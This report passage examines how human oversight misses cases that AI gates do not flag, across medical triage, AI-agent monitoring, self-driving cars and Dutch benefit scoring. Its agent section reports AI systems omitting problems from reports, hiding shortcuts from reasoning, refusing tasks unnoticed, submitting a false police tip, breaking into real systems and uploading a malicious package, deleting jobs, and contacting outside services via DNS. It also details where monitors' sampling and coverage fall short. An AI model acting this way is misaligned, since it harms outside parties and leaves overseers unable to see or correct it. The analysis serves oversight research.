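In three of its seven errors, the AI labelled a cancer as actinic keratosis, a patch of sun damage that sometimes turns into cancer. One of the three was an invasive melanoma. This hospital sends patients with that label to the clinic, so dermatologists found all three cancers. Another hospital might give these patients low priority, and the one with melanoma could then wait while the tumour grew. Which patients a dermatologist sees depends on both the software and the hospital's rule for acting on its output, so two hospitals with identical software can miss different cancers.

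The AI also affects the patients who do reach the clinic, because the dermatologist sees its suggested diagnosis. In 318 biopsied cases that had no remote review, the suggestion was exactly right 28.6% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the dermatologists' own diagnoses. Some of this inaccuracy is deliberate, because missing a melanoma is so dangerous that the program may report one even when a harmless mole is much more likely. That is sensible for deciding who gets an appointment, but a dermatologist could mistake the label for the diagnosis the program rated most likely. Earnshaw and colleagues suggest showing only whether a lesion is probably malignant, premalignant or benign, which would give the dermatologist less information but might make misuse less likely.

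The researchers conclude that ending human review may be premature, although recent UK policy allows the AI to work without it. Their data support keeping the review at this hospital for now. Four known cancers from one department aren't enough to establish how often to expect such misses elsewhere.

### Oral lesions the software didn't flag

The skin-cancer reviewers looked at every case the AI proposed to close, while a screening project in eastern Taiwan had specialists look at all cases. Trained non-specialists photographed the mouths of 602 people with handheld devices in the second half of 2025. Software then marked any lesions green for no action, yellow for follow-up or red for referral to a specialist.

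Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening* that three specialists reviewed all 4,283 usable photographs, including those in which the software had marked nothing. The software had marked 68 lesions red, and the specialists judged 12 of them to be high-risk. They also found four high-risk lesions that the software hadn't marked red. It had marked one yellow and one green, and missed the other two.

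If the specialists had received only the red lesions, they could have found at most 12 of the 16 high-risk lesions, or 75%, though the project's records would have shown a sensitivity of 100%. If they had also received the yellow lesions, they would have had to look at about 345 more to find one more high-risk lesion. The two undetected lesions were not assigned a colour, so no rule about which colours to refer would have sent them to the specialists.

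The 75% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 16 high-risk lesions, and the true figure could be as low as 51% or as high as 90%. The specialists could see the software's marks, which may have drawn their attention away from unmarked areas. Most people had no biopsy, so the standard was the specialists' shared opinion. The analysis also left out 533 photographs that the software rejected as unusable, some after three attempts, so a high-risk lesion visible only in one of those would count as neither a success nor a miss.

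Liu and colleagues describe the software as support for a workflow that people supervise. This was true during the study, when three specialists each read 4,283 photographs. That is nearly 13,000 readings, or about 3,200 for each extra lesion, and a region with few specialists is unlikely to keep that up. If it sent them only the red lesions to save time, it could still call the workflow supervised, but the specialists would no longer catch this kind of miss.

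### Sepsis alerts and the meaning of silence

On a hospital ward, staff see the patient whether or not the software raises an alarm. The best-known example of such software is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the American company Epic built into its health-records system. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can worsen within hours. The model calculates a risk score from the patient's record, and a hospital can have it alert staff when the score passes a threshold.

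*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model flagged 843 of these, a sensitivity of 33%, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

The model failed to flag 1,709 patients with sepsis. Because it was used only to issue alerts, those patients were still covered by the usual ward rounds. If it had decided which patients doctors saw, no doctor would have seen them.

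The alerts also added little to those rounds. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. To reach them, staff would have had to respond to 6,971 alerts, or about 38 per patient. With so many unhelpful alerts, staff could easily learn to ignore the useful ones.

The absence of an alert could also do harm if staff took it as a sign that a patient was well. If staff would have treated 11% of the 1,709 unflagged patients promptly but overlooked them because there was no alert, about 188 people would be treated later. That would cancel the benefit of the alerts even if all 183 patients received faster treatment because of them.

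Ordinary records are unlikely to show how clinicians react when no alert appears. The review *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* found four studies that reported how often clinicians overrode alerts, with rates from 12% to 38%. A computer can log an override because someone has to respond to a message. If there is no alert and a nurse feels reassured and moves on to the next bed, the log doesn't record it.

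Later work gave another reason not to rely on the absence of an alert. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the Epic model did well when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay. When they used only scores from before clinicians had recognised a possible infection, it did about as well as guessing. Orders for tests and treatment are part of the record, so a high score may partly reflect what the doctor already suspects. If so, the model is least informative about patients whom nobody is worried about, for whom reassurance would be most dangerous.

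Epic has since revised the model, and these results provide little information about other alert systems. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review of tools for many conditions, found that eight of 20 studies tested the tools live or prospectively. Performance fell when researchers moved from testing on old records to testing in several working hospitals, but they still reported fewer deaths among high-risk patients. Most of the studies took place at a single hospital.

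It isn't always clear who should test such a tool at each new hospital. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) discusses four cases, including the Epic model, in which hospitals, developers and regulators had not clearly divided responsibility for validating, monitoring and correcting clinical AI.

### When AI reviews the clinician

Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses AI to check clinicians' work, whereas in the arrangements described so far a person checks the AI or works alongside it. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult. A language model called AI Consult reads what the officer enters in the patient's record and comments on the diagnosis and treatment. A green signal means it found no problem, yellow a minor one and red a critical one. The officer can ignore its comments.

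*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes an earlier version of the tool that ran only when the clinician pressed a button and chose one of four prompts. A clinician who is confidently wrong has little reason to ask for a second opinion, so the button would have kept some errors from reaching the AI. The later version checks every consultation automatically.

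Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested the automatic version in 16 clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and followed up their patients by telephone for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. A panel of family doctors judged each reported failure without knowing whether the officer had used the AI.

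Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favoured the AI, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The data were compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

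In a sample of 2,000 consultations, the panel was more likely to rate the officer's written diagnosis, notes and treatment plan as appropriate when the officer had used AI Consult. Because AI Consult comments on records, it might improve them more than it improves care, but the better ratings for treatment plans suggest that some decisions changed too. Patients' recovery also depends on much that happens outside the clinic.

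Officers' responses to red alerts suggest that good advice may have had little effect partly because officers often did not follow it in full. The panel reviewed 1,000 alerts and rated the AI's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their response justified in only 284 cases. Since the warning usually reached the officer and was usually sound, improving the AI's advice would probably help less than finding out why officers did not follow it in full.

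The panel's judgement may be a little unfair to the officers, who had the patient in front of them. For example, an officer might reasonably skip a recommended test because the patient couldn't afford it, and forget to record the reason. But missing explanations seem unlikely to account for most of the 716 unjustified responses.

Red alerts also can't show what the AI missed. AI Consult receives only what the officer enters. If a child has a fever and a stiff neck but the officer doesn't check the neck, the record will mention only the fever, and the signal may well be green. Here the AI is the reviewer, and the clinician decides what reaches it. A better model could prompt the officer for the missing neck finding, but it can't examine the child. Agweyu and colleagues report no count of wrong green signals to compare with the 1,000 red alerts.

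The study found no sign that the tool caused serious harm. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went to hospital, which is too few to rule out rare harms. Running the model cost about four US cents per patient, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without it. Software makes it much more affordable to review every case, though a person still has to act on the result.

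### Independent readings of liver scans

A Chinese hospital used AI as a second reader of liver scans in a trial that enrolled 10,333 patients. According to the trial's registration, China Medical University's *Interventional AI-Human Collaboration for Liver Tumor Diagnosis*, a radiologist read each CT scan without AI while a program analysed it independently. If the two readings differed, a senior radiologist or a panel of specialists made the final diagnosis.

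Xinhua's *Chinese AI diagnostic model detects 15 missed liver cancer cases* (2026) reports that, in two months, an AI program helped doctors find 15 cases in which cancer had spread to the liver and the first radiologist had missed it. Alibaba's DAMO Academy developed the program with Shengjing Hospital and others. The tumours averaged about a centimetre across and were often faint or in unusual places. Radiologists can miss such tumours because they are focused on the original cancer elsewhere in the body.

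The China Science Daily article *两个月发现15例漏诊，达摩院肝癌AI模型登上顶刊* (赵, 2026) describes a 65-year-old who came for a check-up after bladder cancer. Blood tests were normal and the radiologist saw only calcium deposits in the liver, so the doctors had no reason to look again until the AI program identified a tumour that had spread to the liver. They then corrected the report and recommended chemotherapy.

The 15 cancers were only some of the corrections. Yesil (2026), in *AI safety net catches missed liver tumors*, counts 51 overlooked lesions, most of them not malignant, and 37 amended reports. Xinhua implies that all 15 patients' treatment plans changed, but Caixin's *解药｜如何在AI辅助下诊断早期肝癌？* (2026) says that four patients changed treatment immediately. Both could be right if the other changes came later. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show whether finding these cancers earlier helped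 anyone live longer.

Senior radiologists reviewed a case only when the program and the first radiologist disagreed. If both overlooked a tumour, the case went no further, and the trial's count of 15 doesn't include it. This is still much safer than letting the AI alone decide which cases reach a senior radiologist, because a cancer has to be missed in two separate readings to go unreviewed. However, small, faint tumours are hard for both the program and the first radiologist to detect.

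Keeping the readings separate also takes more time. Xinhua reports that in another test, doctors who used the program while reading scans took 27% less time and detected more malignant tumours. A busy hospital might prefer that arrangement, but a radiologist who has seen the program's result can no longer give an independent reading. If the program classifies a scan as normal and the radiologist accepts that result, there is no disagreement to alert a senior colleague.

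### Who keeps watching after launch

The English and Taiwanese studies found missed disease because researchers recorded what happened to cases the software hadn't flagged. Hospitals may not keep doing this once a study ends. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Clinicians helped develop and test nearly all the systems, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch.

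The title claims more than that finding supports. Researchers may leave out a hospital's routine procedures when they write about a new tool, so a lack of reported oversight doesn't prove there was none. Yesil's summary also doesn't name the hospitals or explain how the review chose its studies, and 12 is a small number to generalise from. Some health services do have formal checks. Scotland's eye-screening programme, for example, tests its software twice a year.

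Surveys of hospitals give a less extreme but still concerning picture. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024. Most of those lacked continuous checks for drift, a gradual change in how well the software performs. In the same sample, 47.4% of hospitals didn't evaluate accuracy after deployment.

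*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. That could be true even if most hospitals do some monitoring, since a hospital with 20 tools might check only two.

*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which concerns AI coaching between therapy sessions, advises professionals to ask how often people review the conversations and how the service selects them. It warns that occasional, unsystematic review will probably miss important failures, while reviewing every message would exhaust the clinicians. The same questions apply to a hospital's AI. A hospital whose clinicians meet every month to discuss the alerts they received has continuing oversight by most definitions, but they never discuss the patients for whom the software raised no alert.

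## Records and investigations outside medicine: AI agents, vehicles and public services

AI companies use AI agents to write code and run experiments, and other AI systems do most of the checking. People read a tiny fraction of what the agents do. Like a hospital that discusses only the alerts it received, these companies can miss problems that were never flagged, but they have far more cases.

Outsiders know about this review mainly from the companies' own disclosures and from incidents. An incident can prove that a kind of failure happens but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar cases ended well or went undiscovered, and failures that leave visible damage are more likely to be discovered. The same limits apply to the investigations of a fatal car crash in Arizona and a benefits scandal in the Netherlands.

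### From millions of transcripts to fifty

An AI agent's transcript, also called a trajectory, records its instructions, its actions and usually its written reasoning. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, AI monitors check transcripts and flag suspicious ones. More software then filters out likely false alarms and summarises the rest for people to review. In this process, reviewers receive only the transcripts that the monitors flag and the filter keeps, and the summary affects what they learn about each one.

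In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) collected the published figures for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

| Stage at Anthropic | Transcripts per week |
|---|---|
| Produced on its most-used internal platform | Roughly 50 to 100 million |
| Flagged by AI monitors | Roughly 100,000 |
| Reviewed by people | About 50 |

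The top figure is an estimate based on Anthropic's statement that the monitors flag one or two transcripts per thousand. The other two come from separate Anthropic documents, so they may not cover exactly the same traffic. Together, the three figures suggest that people review about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published comparable figures in March 2026. Its monitor checked tens of millions of internal coding trajectories in five months, according to the trade news site SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts and went to safety and security staff. Many of those came from employees provoking bad behaviour as a test, so the number of real problems was smaller. No real conversation triggered the highest alert level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and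 serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. Pistillo and colleagues put the share sent for review at 0.001% to 0.01%.

Review rates this low don't by themselves show that many problems get through. Suppose 20 of 50 million transcripts are harmful. If the monitors flag 19 of them, the filter passes on 18 and people recognise all 18, the company catches 90% of the harmful transcripts while reading only 50 transcripts, or one in a million. If its staff instead read 50,000 transcripts picked at random, a thousand times as many, they would have only about a one in 50 chance of seeing any of the 20.

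The same published rates would fit a filter that sent two of the 20 to human reviewers and left the other 18 among the false alarms. To tell these possibilities apart, the company needs to know what is in the nearly 100,000 flagged transcripts that people don't read each week, and in the millions that the monitors don't flag.

People who read 50 transcripts a week can't find more than 50 harmful ones, though that may be plenty in an ordinary week. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags, which would take nearly two years to clear at that pace. They accept that reviewers could work faster in an emergency. Flags from one incident would also tend to concern the same agent or fault, so staff might understand the problem after reading a few dozen.

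A different outcome seems at least as worrying. The monitors already produce 20 times as many flags every week, and the filter reduces them to about 50. If the filter also dismissed most of the 5,000 new flags as false alarms, there would be no backlog, and the week would look ordinary to the reviewers.

### Traffic the monitors don't see

A monitor can also miss a transcript because it never receives it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's cybersecurity reading of the company's report, lists how much internal traffic the monitors sampled. One monitor checked all the reasoning-based output from common agent tools. Another checked 25% of the most consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models used tools. According to the blog, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its own risk rating all happened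 in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

At that rate, even a perfect monitor would have a one in 500 chance of seeing any particular transcript. If an incident left traces in 100 transcripts, each independently selected or skipped, there would still be an 82% chance that the monitor saw none of them. Sampling is a poor way to catch rare events, though it can work well for estimating how common a behaviour is.

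Monitoring coverage is limited at both Anthropic and OpenAI, even where they describe it as nearly complete. Pistillo and colleagues point out that Anthropic's assessment covers only its most-used internal platform and that OpenAI reports monitoring in most, not all, deployment settings.

The last step, human review, is the least understood. Outside testers have measured what some of the AI monitors miss, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who read what the monitors pass on. Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't extensively evaluated its summaries or its human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. It is therefore not publicly known, for either company, how likely a harmful action is to reach a person and be recognised. Apollo Research, which describes this gap, in a sense sells its expertise in this kind of testing, but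 the companies' own statements readily confirm the gap.

Code review shows how a company could come to depend on an automated check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an automated Claude reviewer that reads proposed code changes before engineers merge them. A retrospective analysis found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. Engineers had missed these bugs, so catching a third is a real gain for an extra reviewer.

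An analysis of past incidents doesn't show that engineers could safely stop reading the changes the automated reviewer approves. They would then also depend on the reviewer for the bugs they normally catch themselves, and the analysis contains few of those because most never reached the website. Pressure to stop reading the changes is still likely to grow. Anthropic expects human review to slow AI development if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

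### What employees' reports can prove

OpenAI has one check on its monitor that doesn't depend on the monitor's own output. Employees can report odd behaviour through internal channels, and SecurityBrief New Zealand says the monitor flagged every interaction they reported, along with others they hadn't. A single reported interaction without a flag would have proved that the monitor misses some cases.

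The absence of such a case proves less, and how much it proves depends on the number of reports. If employees had reported ten problems and the monitor had flagged all ten, its true sensitivity to problems of that kind could still be as low as 69%. If it had flagged all of 100 reported problems, the lower bound would be 96%.

Even a large number of reports would cover only the kinds of problem that employees notice. For example, agents might cause 100 problems, of which 40 are conspicuous, such as deleted files, and 60 are quiet. If the monitor flags all 40 conspicuous problems and 15 of the quiet ones, its sensitivity is 55%. But if employees report only conspicuous problems, the monitor will have flagged every case they report. The comparison is good evidence that OpenAI's monitor finds what an alert colleague would find, but it provides little evidence about behaviour that neither would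 notice.

### What agents leave out

Monitors and reviewers often rely on an AI agent's own account of its work, either in its reasoning or in a final report. If that account becomes less complete, they catch fewer problems, even if the review process stays the same.

Suppose a developer wants a model to stop taking shortcuts and penalises it in training whenever its written reasoning mentions one. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Before this training, it takes 100 shortcuts and mentions 90. Afterwards, it takes 80 and mentions 40. The number of unmentioned shortcuts has risen from 10 to 40, but a team that counts only mentions sees a fall of more than half and may think the problem is nearly solved.

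A reviewer who examined the finished work might still find those 40 shortcuts. One who relied on the model's reasoning would miss half of all the shortcuts, up from one in ten before the change, even though the model now takes fewer of them.

An agent's final report can similarly mislead a manager if it leaves out a problem the agent ran into. An agent asked to check twelve months of invoices might find no file for March, check the other eleven months, and report that it found no irregularities. The manager would have no reason to ask about March and would have to go back to the source to find the gap, like the doctors who review AI-written notes.

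Something similar seems to have happened at Anthropic, where, according to the investment platform Webull, Claude agents refused parts of an assigned task and the people in charge didn't notice until a manual review three days later. The blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) connects the delay to people now supervising long tasks by checking progress scores, whether tests pass, and summaries written by the model. Refusing may have been the right decision, but a supervisor who doesn't know about a refusal can't judge it or reassign the work.

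People also tend to accept the choices an agent puts in front of them. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which researchers secretly assigned each participant's AI agent an option to favour, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people would have chosen the same option anyway. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about treating a person's approval as independent when the agent has selected the evidence.

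### Problems that surfaced months later

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an exercise in which it had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model submitted the page's form, indicating that it might have information about a case. The police knew nothing about this until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026).

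CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates that notice to 7 October, 81 days after the tip. Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action.

*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports the police's complaint that Anthropic didn't inform them for months. However, according to *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), the company itself took more than two months to find out. If so, most of the delay came from Anthropic's failure to notice the tip, and a rule requiring prompt notice would have saved a few weeks at most.

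When the police looked, they found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Withholding it was correct and saved detectives' time, but it also kept the tip from the people most likely to ask where it had come from. A genuine tip wrongly marked as spam would not have reached them either, and this case doesn't show how often that happens.

The incident did little harm, but it shows that an agent can finish an action on someone else's website long before anyone at its developer reads the transcript. Later review can lead to an apology or a correction, but preventing the action requires a check before it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, describes a classifier that makes such a check for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task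 and alerts a person. It might miss an agent that fills in a form on a page it was told to visit.

More serious incidents also went unnoticed for months. Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. Anthropic found the first three cases by going through old transcripts, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest case went undetected for roughly three months, and Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

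A competitor's announcement led to the discovery of incidents that Anthropic's own monitoring had missed. According to the letter, nothing in the company's response suggests that its systems would ever have caught them. Nobody can know that for certain, but the three months that passed without a discovery give little reason to think they would have.

Anthropic says that its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these tests in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million to Claude for closer reading. This second search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

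This is fairly reassuring about break-ins of the same kind. It is less informative about other kinds of misconduct, because the first scan set aside about 98% of the transcripts for showing no signs of internet access. An agent that falsified the results of an experiment on Anthropic's own computers would leave no such signs. Finding the four incidents again is also an easy test, since Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

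Anthropic also checked whether its newer safeguards would have caught the break-ins. Live monitors that can block an action caught this behaviour reliably. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the case that worried the company most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library and 15 real systems installed it. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor reached the same conclusion from that reasoning. A person who read only the monitor's summary would probably have believed that nothing real had happened.

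### When the log is empty

A review can find no problems because nobody recorded anything to review. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

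A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. If a contractor had asked for help with a weapon, the model might have answered, and no reviewer would have received a flag. The number of flags would have been zero, the same as if every contractor had behaved well.

Anthropic could at least check past activity, because it had kept transcripts. ai.rud.is reports that a Claude model searched them and flagged 62, not counting those from deliberate testing. The company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. The search was another automated filter, so it could have missed something, but the transcripts remain available for a better search.

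In another case described by ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a monitoring record. If the agent had copied files instead, the damage would have been much harder to see, and perhaps nobody would have known to investigate.

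### A warning a fifth of a second before impact

Even a prompt alert helps only if someone acts on it in time. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, an agent used DNS, the internet's address system, to reach an outside chatbot. Pistillo and colleagues report that the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. A faster monitor could have shortened the delay by 15 minutes at most. Most of the delay came after the alert and depended on factors such as how long staff needed to understand it and who had the authority to stop the run.

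A person supervising a self-driving car has far less time to intervene. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigated the crash, reconstructed the final seconds in its 2019 report.

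| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification changes several times between vehicle, bicycle and other object |
| 1.2 | The software recognises that a collision is imminent, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, the car starts to slow down and an alert sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator takes hold of the steering wheel |

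The Uber self-driving car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. Its sensors had detected her in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it kept failing to recognise that she was walking steadily into the car's lane.

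Uber had added the one-second delay deliberately because the software produced false alarms, and braking hard for no reason is also dangerous. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard, and Uber relied on the operator to take control if necessary. But the software did not warn the operator until the second was over.

By then, no operator could have responded. A driver at 44 miles per hour who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry road travels nearly 60 metres before stopping, and so needs a warning about three seconds before the car would reach an obstacle. The radar had detected the woman well before that point, but the alert came long after it. Removing the delay would not have made the alert useful, because 1.2 seconds is also too short for a surprised person to react and stop. Hard automatic braking at that moment could still have reduced the speed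 of the impact considerably.

The operator could have seen the woman through the windscreen without relying on the alert, but was looking down towards a phone for most of the last six seconds and looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because of distraction by the phone throughout the trip.

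So the operator in this crash could have acted despite the gate. The software's alert came too late to be a useful warning, but an attentive operator could have made up for that without the software's help. An earlier alert might also have made up for the operator's inattention.

Uber had also weakened other protections. Some months earlier, it had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. Its managers could watch recordings of the operators at work but rarely did. The Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking didn't operate while Uber's system was driving. The NTSB found that Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its lack of adequate measures against their growing complacency contributed to the crash. People struggle to stay alert for hours in a car that almost always drives safely, so a company that relies on an operator as its main safeguard has to plan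 for lapses.

The crash shows that a system can detect a hazard more than five seconds before impact and still alert the person responsible too late. One crash can't show how often the delay prevented dangerous false alarms, or how often other operators took over in time without an alert.

### High-risk files without the reasons

In public services, a system that selects cases for human review can also do harm through the cases it selects. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to assign risk scores to childcare benefit applications. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand but received no information about why they had scored highly. Not having Dutch nationality was one factor that raised the score.

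The officials therefore had the file and knew that the software had selected it, but not why. One family's score might be high because they claimed for more hours than their childcare centre was open, and another's because the parents are foreign and have a low income. An official who saw these reasons could check the first family's hours in a few minutes and recognise that the second family had shown no sign of wrongdoing. Without the reasons, the official would see only that both families were rated high risk. A missing signature that the official would ignore in an ordinary file might then seem to confirm the rating.

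The reasons might not have helped every official decide better. An official who shared the assumptions built into the model could have taken foreign nationality as a good reason for suspicion. But once that reasoning appeared in the file, a colleague, a court or a journalist could at least have objected to it.

Reviewing files one at a time was also a poor way to find the underlying problem. An official who sees a run of files from foreign parents can't tell whether the model selects too many of them or many such parents happened to apply that month. To find out, someone has to compare the selected applications with those that went through unreviewed. The doctors who worked with a deteriorating AI had a similar difficulty.

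The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and often demanded tens of thousands of euros from them. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and later that year the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data.

The risk model and the missing reasons explain only part of this. Many parents came under suspicion because investigators were pursuing their childcare agency, not because of a score. Officials also interpreted the law so strictly that a small error or an unpaid contribution could cost a family its entire benefit for the year, and even a fully informed official applying that rule would have ruined some families.

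The Dutch case shows that a public authority can require human review while withholding the reasons for suspicion from the reviewers. It doesn't show how many wrongful decisions those reasons would have prevented. Estimating that would require an experiment in which some officials receive the reasons and others review the same files without them.

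## Audits of withheld cases and tests with planted errors

The Dutch officials couldn't judge the risk model from the files it selected. Because of verification bias, an organisation can't find a gate's misses in its records of flagged cases either. To find them, it can have people read a sample of the withheld cases, or plant cases with known errors and count how many the gate and the reviewers catch.

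### Eighty-four negative results

A Mayo Clinic laboratory in the United States tests whether patients treated for chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer, still have cancer cells. An instrument measures about a million cells per sample, a neural network labels each one, and a technologist checks and corrects the labels. In *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach*, Seheult, Otteson and colleagues (2025) explain that missed cancer is harder to notice than a false alarm because the technologist can concentrate on the cells labelled as cancerous, but a missed cancer cell could be in any of the normal groups. In one sample, the network put 400,080 of 418,567 abnormal cells among the normal ones. These cells came from a different cancer, and the developers had trained the network only on chronic lymphocytic leukaemia.

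Every month an expert re-examines 14 randomly chosen negative results, or 84 of the roughly 444 that the laboratory issues in six months. If more than one of the 84 is wrong, the laboratory investigates. Quality engineers call this acceptance sampling. A technologist has already checked these results, so the audit tests the network and the technologist together.

The laboratory wants to be 95% confident that at least 95% of its negative results are right. It falls short of that standard if 23 or more of the 444 are wrong. Suppose exactly 23 are. The chance that the sample contains none of them is the number of ways to choose 84 results from the 421 correct ones, divided by the number of ways to choose 84 from all 444:

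C(421, 84) / C(444, 84) ≈ 0.7%

The chance that it contains exactly one is:

23 × C(421, 83) / C(444, 84) ≈ 4.0%

A batch this bad would therefore pass only 4.7% of the time, just under the 5% the laboratory allows. These probabilities are called hypergeometric, and they apply when each case can be drawn only once. The same formula gives the chance that a better batch would pass.

| Wrong results among 444 | Expected number in the sample | Chance that the audit passes |
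|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 84% |
| 10 | 1.9 | 41% |
| 23 | 4.4 | 5% |

A laboratory with ten wrong results meets the standard but would fail the audit more often than not, because an audit that rarely passes a bad batch on a small sample will also fail some acceptable ones.

The guarantee still allows 22 of the 444 patients with negative results to have cancer. How serious that is depends on how many patients with cancer the laboratory finds. In the validation study, more than half of the samples were positive. With that mix, a laboratory that issued 444 negative results would also correctly identify about 545 positive samples, so 22 misses would leave its sensitivity at 96%. A screening programme that issued as many negative results but found only 20 people with the disease could pass the same audit with a sensitivity of 48%.

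*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) separately reports the share of ill patients whom the software released without review and the rate of illness among everyone it released. An acceptance test like the leukaemia laboratory's sets an upper limit on only the second figure.

### What a clean audit can rule out

Auditors often find no misses at all, which can mean that the gate is excellent or that the sample was too small. If a share p of the withheld cases are misses, the chance that n randomly chosen cases are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit is the one that makes this chance 5%:

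(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. So after n clean audits, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues recommend the rule to lawyers in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*. If a sample of 300 discarded documents contains nothing relevant, probably no more than 1% of all the discarded documents are relevant.

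Suppose a gate withholds a million cases, and reviewers confirm that 500 of the cases it flagged are harmful. One per cent of the withheld cases would be 10,000. The table shows what different numbers of clean audits would rule out.

| Withheld cases audited, all clean | Misses that remain possible | Lowest plausible sensitivity of the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10,000 | 5% |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 33% |
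| 30,000 | 100 | 83% |
| 54,000 | 56 | 90% |

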